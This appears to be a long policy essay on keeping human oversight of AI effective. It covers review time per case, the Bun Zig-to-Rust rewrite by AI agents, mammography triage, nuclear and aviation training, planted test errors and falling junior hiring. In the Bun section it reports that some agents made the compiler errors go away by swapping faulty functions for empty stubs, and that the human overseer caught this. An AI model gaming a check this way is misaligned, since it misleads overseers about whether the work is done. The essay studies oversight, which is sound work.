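Cigna replied that the software only checked whether a diagnosis matched a list of tests and treatments the company covered, that most of the claims were for low-cost items, and that patients had already received the care. If so, doctors may have had little to judge. But then the software was making the decision, and the doctor's signature misled patients into thinking someone had considered their case. Cigna reportedly expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so most wrong denials would never have come back to the doctors who signed them.

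Whether a reviewer has enough time per item depends on the task. Half a second may be enough to see that a chicken is badly bruised, but no one can read a medical file in that time. A regulator could ask how long a careful reviewer needs to find a typical fault, then compare that with the review times in the logs.

### A million lines of code in eleven days

Software companies now face this problem with code. In May 2026 one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to rewrite Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, in 11 days. The agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes running up to 64 agents at a time, which wrote as many as 1,300 lines a minute.

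A careful reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read a program of 535,000 lines. That rate is within the range that SmartBear, which sells code review tools, recommended after studying reviews at Cisco. Eleven days contain only 264 hours. The rewrite added just over a million lines, which would take about 2,500 hours to read.

The main obstacle to reading it all was time, not cost. At the median US developer's wage, 2,500 hours costs about $160,000, slightly less than the $165,000 that the AI usage would have cost at list prices. Ten reviewers could have finished in a little over six weeks, but that would have made the project several times longer. Few companies would accept such a delay if they thought they could get enough assurance without reading everything.

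Sumner relied mainly on three other checks. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons the code was wrong, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The finished program also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks on each main operating system, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running. Finally, Sumner watched the agents' output for signs of trouble, compared much of the new code with the old, and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong.

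Sumner's oversight mattered. When Sumner told the agents to make the program compile (translate into a form the computer can run), some of them got rid of the compiler's errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Someone who looked only at the falling error count would have thought the work was going well, but Sumner noticed the empty functions and told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.

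The result seems good. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and that Anthropic, which owns Bun, has used it in Claude Code since June with few people noticing. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found evidence of the new version in his copy of Claude Code.

The tests and reviewing agents still missed at least 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all of which Bun's team has since fixed. In one case, the agents put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from the version users receive, so the program worked for developers and failed for some users. In another, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names the program could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects reached that limit, although the small test projects never had.

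So tests can replace much of the reading, but only for faults that someone thought to test for. Bun was also an unusually favourable case, because the old program defined the right answer for almost everything the new one had to do, and its tests did not depend on the programming language. A welfare office has no such standard for whether a claimant is too ill to work. If it used past decisions as the test, an AI system could pass by repeating the caseworkers' mistakes.

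### How Swedish hospitals cut reading by 44%

Employers can sometimes cut reviewing time sharply without losing quality. The best evidence comes from the Swedish mammography trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans.

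Lång and colleagues (2023) reported that, for the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group. In the full trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and false alarms barely changed.

Finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that the cut was safe, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The trial therefore also followed the women for two years to count cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 12% fewer of these in the AI group. This could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a substantial increase.

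Several features probably made the cut safe. It removed only second readings, so a radiologist still looked at every scan, and nobody asked that radiologist to read faster. The software sent the remaining second readings to the scans most likely to contain a cancer, where a second reader is most useful and can stay alert more easily. The hospitals also measured what they missed before the change became permanent. The trial can't show how much each feature contributed, and it tested one product in one part of Sweden with fairly experienced radiologists.

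In the poultry plants, USDA removed federal inspectors and had the one who remained check more birds per minute. The Cigna doctors and the GMAC signer were supposed to provide the only human check, so there was no second reading to remove. The contractor is in the same position, and doubling the quota to 800 cases would leave the only person who looks at each claim 36 seconds to do it. A hospital could also undo the benefit of the Swedish design if it used the reduction in readings to give each radiologist twice as many scans an hour, which the trial did not test.

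## Training and keeping skills in practice

Even with enough time for each case, an overseer will miss a fault they don't know how to recognise. Most oversight laws address this by requiring training, but an overseer may need to learn four quite different things.

| What the overseer learns | Example in the welfare office | How people usually learn it | What a general AI literacy course covers |
|---|---|---|---|
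| The task | Judging whether medical evidence supports a claim | Months or years of deciding claims | Nothing |
| The AI system's typical failures | Knowing that it skips scanned letters | Studying its past errors | General points, such as that chatbots invent facts |
| How to resist automation bias | Forming a view before reading the recommendation | Practice on cases where the system is wrong | Usually a warning that the bias exists |
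| How to take over | Deciding claims by hand when the system is down | Drills and regular unaided work | Nothing |

A general course, which probably satisfies Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, leaves most of this untaught.

### Operators who had passed their exams

Nuclear plant operators monitor a process that mostly runs without them, and American regulators have tried for decades to keep them able to step in. Intervention went badly wrong at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, after a minor malfunction shut down one of the plant's reactors and a relief valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The instruments did not show that the valve was open, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. The operators misread the signs, cut the emergency cooling to a trickle and left the core without enough water for several hours. The reactor was beyond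 repair by the time anyone understood the problem, according to the *Operator Licensing History* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that poor training contributed significantly to the accident. Yet the plant's training met the NRC's standard, and its candidates scored above the national average in licensing exams. The exams evidently didn't measure whether someone could cope with a confusing failure. Forrest Remick, a former operator and examiner, had complained in 1975 that operators were memorising answers to pass exams when they needed to understand reactors.

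Derivan, who worked at an Ohio plant where a similar valve had stuck open in 1977, defends the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Operators had been trained never to let the tank that controls the reactor's pressure fill up with water. When the valve stuck open, the water level in that tank rose even though the reactor was losing water, so the crew cut the flow of water into the reactor. If Derivan is right, more of the same training would have made the mistake more likely.

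### What the NRC and the industry changed

The NRC raised the pass mark for the written exam from 70% to 80%, demanded more experience from senior operators, and required two of them on each shift instead of one. It also made simulator training compulsory. A simulator lets a crew practise handling an accident they will probably never see, and lets an examiner watch how they do it.

The industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began accrediting training programmes in 1983. A plant has to work out what each job requires, build the training from that analysis, and check whether the training works. The NRC left this voluntary until a court ruled in 1990 that Congress had ordered binding requirements. The NRC's *Training and Qualification* dates the final rule to April 1993, 14 years after the accident.

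Accreditation can expose a loss of skill before an accident does. In 2004 a quarter of the crews operating the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island failed a test of shutting it down safely in adverse conditions. AP's *Three Mile Island plant reaccredited* reports that the accrediting board put the plant on probation, the owner made 450 changes to its training and corrective action programmes, and every crew passed in 2005.

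Frequent testing also puts stress on operators. In 1987 the NRC decided that every operator had to pass an exam run by the agency during each six-year licence. One shift supervisor called the exam week worse than a year in Vietnam, and both the NRC and the plants feared that good operators would quit. In 1994 the NRC dropped the general requirement and concentrated on checking the plants' own programmes.

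### Why training can't take all the credit

American reactors became much more reliable after these reforms. Their output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to less than one. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, agrees in *Nuclear Worker Training* that the training rules improved safety.

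Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from training, because other reforms affected the same plants in the same years. The NRC made plants redesign confusing control rooms and add displays that summarise the reactor's safety status. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to what the instruments showed without first diagnosing the cause. This reduced the skill operators needed in an emergency, which may have helped as much as the extra training. Better maintenance would also have made shutdowns rarer.

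These figures mainly describe normal operation, but operators matter most in rare emergencies. A plant that seldom shuts down also gives its operators less practice at shutting it down. Regulators noticed this in the late 1960s, when they expected larger reactors to run longer without a break. From 1973 they required refresher programmes. Bainbridge later concluded more generally that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely intervene in them.

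Training also doesn't ensure that operators stay awake on duty. On 31 March 1987, days after publishing new licensing rules, the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because its operators and shift supervisors routinely slept on duty. They had also played video games and held rubber-band fights. INPO blamed the company's top managers, who had tolerated low standards for years, and the board replaced the chairman and president.

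### The adviser who could not touch the controls

From January 1980, the NRC required every nuclear plant to have a "shift technical advisor" on duty. The advisor needed a science or engineering degree, or the equivalent, and special training in accidents. The advisor's job was to help the shift supervisor work out what was happening, without operating the controls or commanding the crew. Someone who isn't operating the controls has more time to ask whether the crew has misunderstood the situation.

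Some commissioners wanted the operators themselves to have degrees. In 1982 an expert panel advised against it, because few good graduates would want the job and those who took it might soon leave. The panel also found no clear evidence that graduates did better in similar jobs that demand vigilance. This weakens the case for the technical qualification that Germany requires of people who supervise driverless vehicles.

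The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) meant the shift technical adviser to be temporary, until operators were better qualified and control rooms easier to read. *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane, 2021) explains that the NRC never defined how much improvement would be enough. In 1985 the NRC let plants give the role to one of the senior operators already required on the shift, and said it preferred this arrangement. The combined post saves a salary, and its holder knows the plant well. However, that person also belongs to the crew whose judgement they are supposed to question.

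Every operating American reactor still had an adviser on shift in 2021, often a senior operator. That year NRC staff approved a staffing plan with no adviser for NuScale's design, in which three people can run up to 12 small reactors. NuScale had originally proposed a crew of six that included an adviser. Its software now monitors the safety functions that an adviser would check, and the reactors can stay safe for at least 72 hours without human action. NuScale also tested crews on a simulator, and they correctly recognised and handled the emergencies.

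In March 2026 the NRC (2026) issued a new licensing rule for advanced reactors. The rule (eCFR, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*) requires a plan for making "engineering expertise" available to the crew in all conditions, but it doesn't require an adviser position. The NRC changed the wording during drafting so that the expert could be somewhere else. This is reasonable for a reactor where people have three days to find help, but it would be a poor model for an AI system that can do harm within minutes, because an expert who has to read the logs first may be too late.

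### Which of pilots' skills fade

Airline pilots spend most of each flight supervising an autopilot. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the reasoning that automation normally spares them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

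A larger study, published by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann in 2016, found that manual skill fades too. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

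The two results are compatible. Casner's team graded how well the pilots flew overall, while the German study measured small deviations that a grader might accept. Casner's sample of 16 pilots was also too small to reveal a modest loss of skill. Airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul routes at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap in the German study.

Casner's result is more relevant to most overseers of AI, because their work is almost entirely reasoning. It also suggests that someone who thinks along with the system may keep more of their skill than someone who waits for an alarm. The study can't prove this, since pilots with weaker skills may have found it harder to stay engaged.

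American regulators now ask for more hand flying. In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable. Later that year, the FAA's *Qualification Service and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) required simulator training in tasks such as flying slowly by hand and flying without a reliable airspeed reading, as the crew of Air France 447 had to. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. In 2022 the FAA advised them to adopt policies that let pilots practise on ordinary flights.

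These measures mostly address control of the aircraft, not the reasoning that the pilots in Casner's study found hardest. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general also reported that the FAA had no adequate process for checking whether airlines kept pilots proficient at manual flying.

### Teaching people to catch AI errors

A 2025 trial in Pakistan suggests that a chatbot's errors can mislead people even after a substantial AI course. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others. The course may have prevented some mistakes, but the trial had no untrained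 group for comparison.

Such courses can still make AI more useful, though a doctor can learn to get better answers from a system without learning to notice when its answers are bad. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which doctors may have gained more from chatbots when they also received literacy training.

In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared types of training in an experiment. They reported that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid, but did not help them notice events the aid had not flagged, the equivalent of an unmarked growth in a colonoscopy.

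Letting trainees experience an automated system's failures seems more promising than warning them that it can fail. In 2008 Jennifer Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated process with an automated adviser. Those who experienced some of the adviser's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely.

Many organisations do the reverse and introduce a system with examples of its best work, which is risky. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that in the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists, the first ten suggestions were always correct, to make the system seem credible. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's first encounters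 with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

Knowledge of the task therefore protects people, but only partly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the bias was far weaker at the higher training level, with an odds ratio of 0.09. The study is too small to establish the size of the effect, and the residents read text descriptions instead of images.

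*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. Cadets switched from their own answer to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of cases, and the public did so in 9.0%. The cadets did not show a similar advantage in accepting correct advice. West Point selects its students, so the comparison can't show whether its training caused the difference.

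Motivation may explain some of what looks like a lack of skill. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all had experts doing tasks from their own jobs, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. No course would fix that for the contractor with 400 cases a day, whose job also rewards speed.

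### Planting errors on purpose

Employers can combine practice with testing by planting faults among real items. Airports have done this with "threat image projection", which occasionally adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software reveals whether the image was planted. It also tells the screener about any planted image they missed. GAO said in 2001 that the system was meant to keep screeners alert, measure their performance and train them to spot harder objects.

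Planting threats in the images makes them less rare for the screener. A screener who checks 1,000 bags a day and finds a real gun about once in eleven years will see five threats a day if the software plants one in every 200 bags. Research on rare targets suggests this should reduce misses, but it will probably also increase false alarms. False alarms rose when Epping and colleagues gave people more cancerous cells among the images with known answers.

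Planted errors also show an employer how many faults the overseer misses, which ordinary records don't. But a reliable estimate takes many planted errors. If an overseer catches 70% of 30 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 86%. With 300, the range narrows to about 65% to 75%.

If one case in 100 contains a planted error, the contractor would reach 300 planted errors in 75 working days, while the employee who reviews 20 cases a day would need almost seven years. Employers who give reviewers time to be careful will therefore have to plant errors more often or combine the results of several colleagues. Even then, the estimate covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

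Bainbridge accepted that artificial signals could help people stay alert but warned against deliberately increasing the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. Airport screening largely avoids this problem because a planted gun appears to be a passenger's fault and gives the screener no reason to distrust the X-ray machine. A planted error in an AI recommendation, however, looks like a failure of the AI system.

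Suppose 1% of the welfare system's recommendations are faulty and the office plants errors in another 5%. Caseworkers would see about six times as many faults as the system makes. They might then ignore its recommendations and redo every case, which would defeat the purpose of buying it. Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

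Some distrust may be useful if overseers currently accept too much. The office could limit the damage to trust by revealing each planted error as soon as the caseworker responds and by publishing the system's real error rate. The software would also have to remove every planted error before it could affect a claimant.

### What practice without AI would cost

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, with simulator practice as the alternative if managers found that idea laughable. Existing jobs give some idea of the time involved:

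| Arrangement | Approximate share of working time |
|---|---|
| Two to four days a year in a simulator, as for many airline pilots | 1–2% |
| Two hours of unaided work in a 40-hour week | 5% |
| Half an hour of unaided work in an eight-hour shift | 6% |
| One week of training in every five or six, common for American nuclear operators | 17–20% |

When the practice is real work, output falls by less than these shares. If reviewing an AI-assisted case takes *a* minutes, deciding a case without AI takes *u* minutes, and people spend a share *p* of their time on unaided work, output falls by *p*(1 − *a*/*u*).

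If the employee with 24 minutes per case needs an hour to decide one by hand, they would decide two cases in two hours of weekly practice instead of five. They would then finish 97 cases a week instead of 100, so an office with 100 such employees would need about three more to decide as many cases as before.

This money would pay for checks on the AI system as well as practice. If caseworkers decide these claims before seeing the system's recommendations, the office can compare the two. With 100 caseworkers each doing two claims a week for 44 weeks, it would have 8,800 independent checks a year. Each disagreement would identify a claim to review, though it wouldn't prove that the system was wrong.

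Nobody knows whether two hours a week is enough. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still did about half their examinations without AI, so if AI caused the drop in their detection rate, 5% could be far too little. The right amount probably depends on how skilled the person already is. A caseworker with ten years' experience may only need to maintain their skills, but the contractor never learned to decide a claim and would first need months of caseworker training.

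## Career paths and the supply of future overseers

The welfare office can train the contractor as a caseworker only if it still has claims for a beginner to decide and experienced caseworkers to learn from. People gain the judgement they later use to check a machine by doing this kind of work. A career path also includes the jobs an overseer can move on to, such as team leader. A caseworker who moves to checking already has the judgement but may have no job to move on to afterwards, while the contractor has neither.

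### Whether the job leads anywhere

If oversight jobs don't lead to better ones, ambitious people won't apply or won't stay, and employers will keep losing reviewers who have just learned how the system fails. In the 1990s, high turnover left airport checkpoints with mostly inexperienced screeners. The reviewers who stay gain experience, but they have less reason to impress anyone.

A post that leads to promotion attracts ambitious people, but it can also weaken checking. Many companies use internal audit, the department that checks their own accounts and procedures, as a training post for future managers. Margaret Christ and colleagues reported in 2015 that companies that rotated staff through internal audit had lower-quality financial reporting than companies that didn't. Rotating auditors have less time to learn the job, and they may soon work for a manager whose department they are auditing.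 Companies choose whether to rotate their auditors, though, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

An employer can also promote overseers while keeping them in oversight. American air traffic controllers, for example, can earn more by moving to busier airports, where they do the same job with harder traffic. Promoting overseers this way keeps their experience in oversight, and they don't have to please the people they check to get ahead.

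### The generational argument

Most people who check AI output today learned to recognise bad work by doing the same work themselves, starting with its simplest parts. AI now does many of those parts, so employers have less reason to hire beginners or to give them anything difficult. As the experienced people retire, their successors may lack the same judgement. Bainbridge raised the same concern about plant operators in 1983.

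An employer might foresee the problem and still do nothing, because training a beginner costs money now and a rival may later hire the person away. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) analyses a related problem with a mathematical model of an economy where beginners learn by working beside experts. Much of an expert's knowledge is tacit, or hard to write down, so beginners have to learn it on the job. They have no savings, and they can't borrow against their future earnings because a lender could not repossess their skill. Instead, they accept low wages for routine work in exchange for training. When a machine does that work better, they have less to offer the best experts.

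In Ide's model, this can slow the spread of skill even if every beginner still finds a job, because beginners become exactly as skilled as the person who trains them. Suppose an excellent lawyer used to train four juniors and now needs only two, so the other two go to work for a mediocre lawyer. Only two of the four then become excellent lawyers, instead of all four.

The opposite happens if AI saves the excellent lawyer enough supervision time to take on more cases and train six juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the more pessimistic version better, but that evidence doesn't yet show where displaced juniors end up.

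### Surgical trainees and the robot

*Shadow Learning* (2018) describes two studies by the management researcher Matt Beane. In one, he spent two years observing how trainees learned traditional and robotic surgery at five sites. The other used interviews about surgical training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

In traditional surgery, the senior surgeon and the resident (the trainee) both have their hands in the patient, and the resident takes over more of the operation as they improve. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon can do the whole operation from a console. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident who would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour operation. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice".

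Only a minority of residents became competent with the robot, and they did so by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed in the abstract, although their teachers valued realistic practice. They also looked for chances to operate with little supervision, for example in departments where the senior surgeons knew less about the robot than the residents did. Beane concluded that this produced overspecialised surgeons and too few experts to meet demand.

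The studies suggest that a hospital can employ many trainees and still produce too few experts if the trainees spend their time watching. These residents were not learning to check an AI system, however, because a surgical robot moves only when the surgeon moves it.

Beane also describes research by Callen Anthony at an investment bank that used software to help value companies. Junior analysts had to fetch the raw reports and pass them to senior partners, who interpreted them alone. One group ignored this practice and did the analysis together. This took longer and introduced mistakes that were hard to catch. But the difficult work trained the juniors, and it led the group to discover that different software packages sometimes gave valuations of the same company that were billions of dollars apart.

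### What has happened to entry-level hiring

US employers are hiring fewer young people for the work AI does best. That would be expected if AI is closing the path into oversight, but economists disagree about the cause.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

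The gap came from reduced hiring, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) also found that the main change was fewer people entering work rather than layoffs.

Some economists blame interest rates for the fall in job advertisements. Two economists at Google, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), point out in *Looking for the Ladder* that advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022, just as the US Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline* reports a similar early decline, based on LinkedIn profiles and unemployment data.

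Iscenko and Curto Millet add that any hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group automatically. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. It loses a quarter of its 22-to-25-year-olds, because the oldest of them turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups keep their size because younger colleagues age into them.

Interest rates can't easily explain why the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, estimates that they account for at most a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment. It also finds that hiring dropped almost as soon as ChatGPT came out. That timing is a problem for both sides, since few employers could have automated junior work so quickly, although some may have paused hiring because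 they expected to automate it.

The gap may be partly due to technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and then stopping, but it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

Remote work is harder to rule out. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. They argue that blaming AI is premature because the jobs most exposed to it can often be done from home. When they tested AI exposure and remote work separately, each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025.

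Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and adjusted for several of these explanations:

| What they adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

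The last two figures could be due to chance. Education may be a rival explanation, but AI may also have its effect through education, since chatbots are good at supplying the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring. In *No Widespread Displacement*, the same economists report that employment has grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. If AI is the cause, employers are coming to value experience more while offering fewer people the chance to gain it.

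A more direct test is whether the employers that use AI are the ones cutting back on young staff. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked their answers to official employment records. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The records end in December 2024, though, before most companies had AI agents that could take over whole tasks from a junior.

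*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used the résumés of 65 million American workers and found that fewer people were entering junior roles. The paper identified which firms used AI partly from their job advertisements, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements show who really uses the tools.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in summer 2026. Hiring in occupations exposed to AI could still have fallen, because graduates who can't get jobs as programmers may find other work. Those graduates wouldn't gain the programming experience they would need to check code in ten years' time.

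AI probably explains some of the decline in junior hiring, but possibly only a small part. The clearest case is Anthropic, where the junior share of technical hiring fell sharply and some managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

### How a shortage of reviewers would develop

A fall in junior hiring takes years to reduce the number of experienced people. Suppose an agency has 100 experienced reviewers, 4 of whom leave each year, and needs 8 years to train a replacement. To keep its numbers steady, it recruits 4 beginners a year and has 32 in training. If it halves its intake to 2, it saves money on trainees' wages and still has 100 reviewers for the next 8 years, because the people already in training keep qualifying at the old rate. After that, 2 people qualify each year and 4 leave, so by year 18 the agency has 80 reviewers.

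If the agency waits until then to restore its old intake, the number keeps falling for another eight years, to 64. It then stays at 64 unless the agency recruits more than 4 people a year.

The example assumes that 4 people leave each year no matter how many remain. If 4% of the reviewers leave each year instead, the agency has about 83 in year 18 and eventually settles at 50.

Whether 80 reviewers are too few depends on how many the agency needs by then:

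| Change in reviewers needed | Needed in year 18 | Available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 3% a year | 170 | 80 | 90 too few |
| Stays the same | 100 | 80 | 20 too few |
| Falls 1% a year | 83 | 80 | 3 too few |
| Falls 3% a year | 58 | 80 | 22 to spare |

The agency avoids a shortage in year 18 if its need falls by about 1.2% a year, which is small compared with the cut in readings in the Swedish mammography trial. But AI can also create more work to check, as it has for Anthropic's engineers.

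The example also includes only the number of reviewers, not their skill. If Ide is right, an agency could still have 100 reviewers in year 18 but catch fewer faults, because more of those reviewers learned from mediocre colleagues.

### Why the shortage may not matter

AI could help juniors learn faster. If the agency's new recruits qualified in 4 years instead of 8, some would qualify alongside the last of the old trainees. The agency would have 108 reviewers in year 8, would not drop below 100 until after year 12, and would have 88 in year 18. Faster training would delay the shortage but would not make up for the missing recruits. It would also halve the time the agency needs to correct a recruitment mistake.

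Employers may respond to faster learning by hiring fewer beginners. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models how AI changes the balance between junior and senior staff. In the model, when AI raises productivity, firms temporarily freeze junior hiring, then return to the old balance. When AI speeds up learning, they permanently employ fewer juniors for each senior. This need not cause a shortage of seniors if enough juniors qualify to replace those who leave.

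The experiments with programmers and students gave mixed results on whether people learn faster with AI. In Denmark, chatbot users were somewhat more likely than non-users to have switched occupations, most often into IT support and office work. This suggests AI helps people start unfamiliar jobs, but they may still be unable to tell when the chatbot is wrong.

Oversight might also become a skilled, well-paid trade that people learn directly. Air traffic controllers, for example, monitor planes to prevent collisions without first having to work as pilots. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), American controllers need a degree in the subject and several years of on-the-job apprenticeship, and their median pay was $131,000 in 2021.

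But controllers learn by directing real aircraft, so every shift gives them practice at the skill they need. Someone who learns by checking a reliable AI system sees few faults and may never find out about the ones they missed. Planted errors could provide some of this practice. Direct training seems most likely to work when a fault is easy to recognise once someone looks at it. Training a reviewer to notice what the system left out will be much harder.

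Finally, AI may improve faster than the shortage develops. The agency's numbers do not start to fall until year 8, and ChatGPT is only four years old. If AI systems can check one another better than people can check them by 2034, the agency will have saved the wages of 16 trainees and lost little. AI systems seem quite likely to reach that point for routine checks, such as whether a file is complete.

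Relying on AI to do the checking is a riskier bet when the judgements are difficult. An agency that stopped training people for this reason might later have nobody who could test whether the AI was checking well. If it trains too many reviewers, it wastes some wages and can cut its intake the following year, but if it trains too few, it has to wait eight years for the next recruits to qualify.

### What data would settle the argument

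The hiring studies measure how many young people have jobs, not what they learn in them, which is what the generational argument is about. An employer could test that argument by planting errors and comparing reviewers who have years of experience deciding claims with equally able reviewers trained only to check. If both groups caught about the same share of the errors, including omissions, people could learn oversight without first doing the work, and the fall in junior hiring would matter much less.

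To find out whether AI speeds up learning, hospitals and law firms could record how long recruits take to reach a fixed standard when working unaided, and how many hours they spend practising instead of watching. Ide recommends tracking which firms and mentors juniors end up with, since a count of entry-level jobs would miss a decline in training quality. A new round of the Danish survey could show whether employers that use AI agents now hire fewer juniors than those that don't.

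It is harder to measure whether AI is reducing the need for skilled reviewers faster than their supply is shrinking. An employer may review fewer decisions because it needs fewer reviews or because it cannot find enough skilled reviewers, and the number of reviews alone would not show which. To find out, independent experts would have to recheck a random sample of decisions each year and count the errors that were missed.

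## Does the role have to degrade?

A degraded oversight role keeps its title and responsibility but has lost the time, skill or authority needed to do the job. There is an argument that oversight jobs naturally end up this way. It has five premises:

1. Good oversight mostly produces non-events, such as a wrong refusal that never reaches the claimant, so its value is hard to see.
2. Organisations cut work that shows no output.
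3. Worse conditions lower the share of faults that overseers catch.
4. Nobody counts the faults that overseers miss, so the decline stays hidden.
5. No outside force restores the role.

If all five hold, the role degrades and stays degraded. But each premise describes a tendency, and there are exceptions to every one.

| Premise | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Good oversight produces non-events | NASA shrank its safety offices after successful shuttle flights | Radiologists who screen mammograms find tumours, which a hospital can count |
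| Organisations cut what shows no output | Uber took the second person out of its test cars | TSA raised airport screeners' pay without public evidence that they were catching more |
| Worse conditions lower detection | Patients did slightly worse when anaesthesiologists covered more operations | Private screeners did about as well as federal ones without a federal officer's status |
| Nobody counts missed faults | Few of the patients whose claims Cigna denied were expected to appeal | Simulator tests exposed nuclear crews who could not shut a reactor down safely |
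| No outside force restores the role | NASA's safety offices still lacked independence when Columbia was lost | Regulators tightened nuclear operators' training after Three Mile Island |

The last two premises matter most. If somebody counts the missed faults, managers can see the decline, and if a regulator or customer can then force them to fix it, the decline need not last.

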